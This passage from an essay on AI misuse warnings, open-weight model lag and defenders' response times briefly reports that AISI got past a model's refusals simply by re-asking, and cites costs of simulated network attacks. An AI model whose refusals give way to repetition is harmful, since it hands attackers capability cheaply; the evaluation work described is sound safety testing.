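| Misleading news | NewsGuard lists 49 largely AI-written news sites, May 2023 | 4 years 3 months | Over 1,200 such sites by May 2025 |
| Phishing and spam | OpenAI reports state hackers drafting phishing text, February 2024 | 5 years | About half of spam by April 2025 |
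| Impersonation | OpenAI reports invented people behind fake accounts, May 2024 | 5 years 3 months | No good estimate |

The spam figure comes from the email security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University, who put AI's share at 51%. Its share of targeted scams against businesses was only 14%, perhaps because criminals who write to a few chosen victims have less need to save time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

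The impersonation in the table involves invented people. Criminals who imitate a real person mostly use voice, and they were already doing harm this way in 2019, when they faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

### How much harm it did

In May 2024, OpenAI first reported removing influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. None of the operations relied on AI alone, according to Michigan Public (2024). Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for OpenAI, said AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main difficulty, which was getting the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

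Most later cases fit that description. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake Israeli research institute with a website full of copied academic work. The institute seems to have reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts that posted comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI grades such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2.

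*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated the impact of a Russian operation in Latin America a 5 and that of an Iranian operation a 4, its first high-impact cases. The Russian group circulated a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

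Even these campaigns relied heavily on people. The Russian group ran a research centre whose local staff wrote most of what it published and apparently did not know who they worked for. OpenAI said both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI assesses its own cases. It also sees only its own users, so a group running an open model on its own computers would not appear in these reports.

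Independent studies of the 2024 elections also found less harm than people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine Wired. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the others would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections. These studies mostly cover images, audio and video, which are easier to spot than text.

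OpenAI's 2019 list of predicted misuses was right, but it concentrated on the cost of writing. Finding an audience was harder, and the platforms were already checking accounts and networks to prevent it, regardless of who wrote the posts.

### How long a warning lasts now

The formal warning period for GPT-2 was six to nine months, and defenders had years more because criminals were slow to act. Defenders can't plan on that delay, though they can at least measure how long open-weight models take to catch up.

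*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between the release of an open model's parameters and the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. For those 64 days, that level of ability was available only from companies that could refuse customers. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because it widens daily until a better open model appears. Other leading open models released since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out.

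The gap between open and closed models is longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched closed models four months older on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

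| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models can still be dangerous while they lag in hacking. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, by asking again. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's, so an attacker can afford many more tries with the cheaper models.

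For Claude Mythos Preview, the period may already be over. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared just under seven months after Anthropic's announcement, scores higher on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5, the first public model of that class. But the index measures general ability, and open models have tended to do worse at hacking. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3, they placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital.

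Institutions work on a different timescale.

| Measure | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl's fix for its one serious flaw | Report, 15 September 2026 | Release, 14 October 2026 | 29 days |
| NIST's ban on voice comparison | Draft that still allowed it, August 2024 | Final rules, July 2025 | 11 months |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Signature, September 2024 | Start of duties, August 2026 | 23 months |
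| The EU's marking duty | AI Act in force, August 2024 | Duty applies, August 2026 | 24 months |
| First C2PA standard | Adobe's project announced, November 2019 | Publication, January 2022 | 26 months |

Only the software fix would fit in the gap. The table also understates how long the other responses take, since it leaves out the years of drafting before a law and the purchasing that follows a standard. Purchasing is slow too, which is probably why Bank of Ireland went ahead with voice authentication despite OpenAI's advice.

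In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) make the same point about biological weapons. A few weeks may have been enough for software companies, but vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and sturdier infrastructure take far longer, so governments have to start before the dangerous model exists. In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

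### When telling people helps

In a period this short, an announcement may help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper because they thought both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed reasoning from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, who copied GPT-2, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his team published one, he wrote that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness, as in information security.

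The borrowed argument depends on three facts about software: a fix usually exists, automatic updates spread it easily, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Where these don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in every building.

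Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who gains most from a publication. The most gain goes to groups that can apply a method but couldn't have invented it, because excellent researchers would have made the discovery themselves and people without any skill can't use it. For GPT-2, that would be a competent spammer. They reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish soon, because every researcher could use it. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

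The flaw that Anthropic reported to curl in September 2026 meets all three criteria. One small team was able to repair it. The repair reaches users through ordinary updates, though not at once. Other people were searching the same code with similar tools, so keeping quiet about the flaw would not have protected users for long.

Cloned voices are harder to defend against because they exploit customers' habit of trusting familiar voices, which nobody can update centrally. Criminals already had the tools in March 2024, so OpenAI's announcement can't have helped them much, but it couldn't do much for customers either. A bank, however, can switch off voiceprint authentication for everyone with one decision. By this reasoning, OpenAI's most specific request, that banks phase out voice authentication, was also its most useful. Banks still mostly ignored it, which suggests that an easy, effective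 fix is not enough when those who have to apply it gain little from doing so.

### Four explanations of the record

The case that warnings work is strongest for software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release using a model that attackers did not have. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think companies like Mozilla may have needed no more than the few weeks' head start they got. Kapoor and Narayanan generally oppose restrictions on AI models, but in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders useful time. For GPT-2, the best evidence is that Hugging Face and the GROVER team held back large models of their own, which OpenAI says they did following its example.

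Others think defenders wasted their chance, as Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation said of platforms and AI video. Some of the neglected steps were easy, so difficulty can't excuse all of the inaction. Platforms could have read each other's labels, and schools could have written down a rule about chatbots. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way government works, at least in the United States. The federal government can issue an order to one AI company much more easily than it can prepare a whole society, because that requires passing laws, finding money and getting many agencies to cooperate, which it does badly.

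Jack Clark's lesson from GPT-2 was that forecasters are bad at predicting when a harm will come, which supports a more forgiving view of defenders who waited. A platform that bought the best text detector of 2019 would have spent money on a tool that did very badly in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test, so waiting was arguably the right decision. This defence doesn't apply to changes in procedure, such as dropping voiceprints, which would have remained useful however good the generators became.

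The last possibility is that the defences would have come without the warnings. DARPA was already funding research on manipulated video in 2016, and other AI tools had led to hundreds of repairs in curl before Mythos Preview scanned it. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, which have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could download fuzzers freely, and defenders made them a standard tool without a period of restricted access. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rougher, with teenagers knocking major websites offline. Their history is good evidence that defenders catch up eventually, but the purpose of a warning is to help them catch up sooner.

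### Evidence that could separate cause from coincidence

Documents from the start of a project are the most direct evidence. Microsoft's paper on certifying media, for example, gives synthetic media as its reason. But organisations write such documents for an audience, and budgets are harder to slant. If a bank first budgeted for replacing voiceprints after March 2024, and had suffered no fraud in between, OpenAI's request that month would be a likely cause. The public comments on NIST's draft that still allowed voice comparison could also show whether anyone cited the request.

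Project Glasswing offers a better comparison than most, because about 50 organisations got the model in April 2026 and about 150 more got it from June. Anthropic chose the first group because so many others depend on those organisations' software, so the two groups differed from the start. A fair test of early access would compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired by June, taking into account how fast each was repairing them before April. Nobody has published the figures needed to do this.

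Stable Diffusion, an image generator, arguably came without a warning, since Stability AI published its parameters on 22 August 2022, only twelve days after announcing it. Defenders still moved faster than they had for text, which had come with a warning. Stability AI's code put an invisible watermark in each image, though users could delete the line that did it. In 2023 Adobe attached signed records to its generator's images and Google introduced SynthID. ChatGPT's text had no watermark until late 2026, more than seven years after the GPT-2 announcement.

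The comparison has problems as evidence against warnings. OpenAI had shown its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and admitted people from a waiting list, so anyone paying attention had four months' notice of what was coming. The C2PA standard was also ready by then, partly because of the earlier alarm about deepfakes. A picture also has far more room for a hidden mark than a paragraph does.

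The harm also came sooner. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported nearly 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse on a single forum. Unlike propaganda, such images do harm even if few people see them. Defenders may simply have responded to visible harm, in which case the warning mattered less than the speed of the misuse.

### Who pays and who bears the loss

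Suppose a defence costs c a year, the misuse has a probability p of happening in that year, the damage would be L, and the defender bears a share s of it. If the defence works, a defender who considers only its own money will pay for it when

p × s × L > c

A bank might face a 5% chance of a £10 million fraud, with half the loss falling on its customers. Its own expected loss would be £250,000, so it wouldn't spend £400,000 on prevention, even though the total expected loss would be £500,000. It would spend the money if a warning persuaded it to raise its estimate to 10%, or if a rule made it bear the whole loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost.

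In many of the other defences, the defender bears only a small share of the loss. A platform can profit from a fake video while the person in it suffers. Volunteers who maintain open-source software lose little when criminals attack its users. Deezer is an exception because its own musicians lose money to fake plays. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that attackers usually need less coordination than defenders. A signed record, for instance, reaches a reader only if several companies all do their part.

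Developers also need a reason to warn. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, two months after the company drew attention to the danger of such models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who find a dangerous biological capability in their next model might now hesitate to tell officials. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the government's voluntary framework for early access doesn't cover open models, even though releasing them ends defenders' buffer.

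### Do early alarms make later ones less believable?

There seems to be no study of whether the GPT-2 warning made people take later AI warnings less seriously. The closest research is on weather warnings, and its findings are mixed. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. Dow and Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuations but missed the area, and found that the false alarms had little effect on whether people would leave the next time.

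Events in 2026 give some support to both. Daniel Stenberg described the excitement over Mythos Preview as marketing, much as critics had in 2019, but he was judging its results on his own code. Four months later he was fixing a serious flaw that Anthropic had found. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who dismisses most such fears, conceded that the hacking risk was "more on the real side". Even if GPT-2 had made people less trusting of warnings, a prominent sceptic still believed one seven years later.

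Weather forecasts are easier to check than AI developers' warnings because everyone can see by the next morning whether the storm came. When an AI warning leads to repairs and no attack follows, the public can't tell whether the repairs prevented an attack or the warning was a false alarm.
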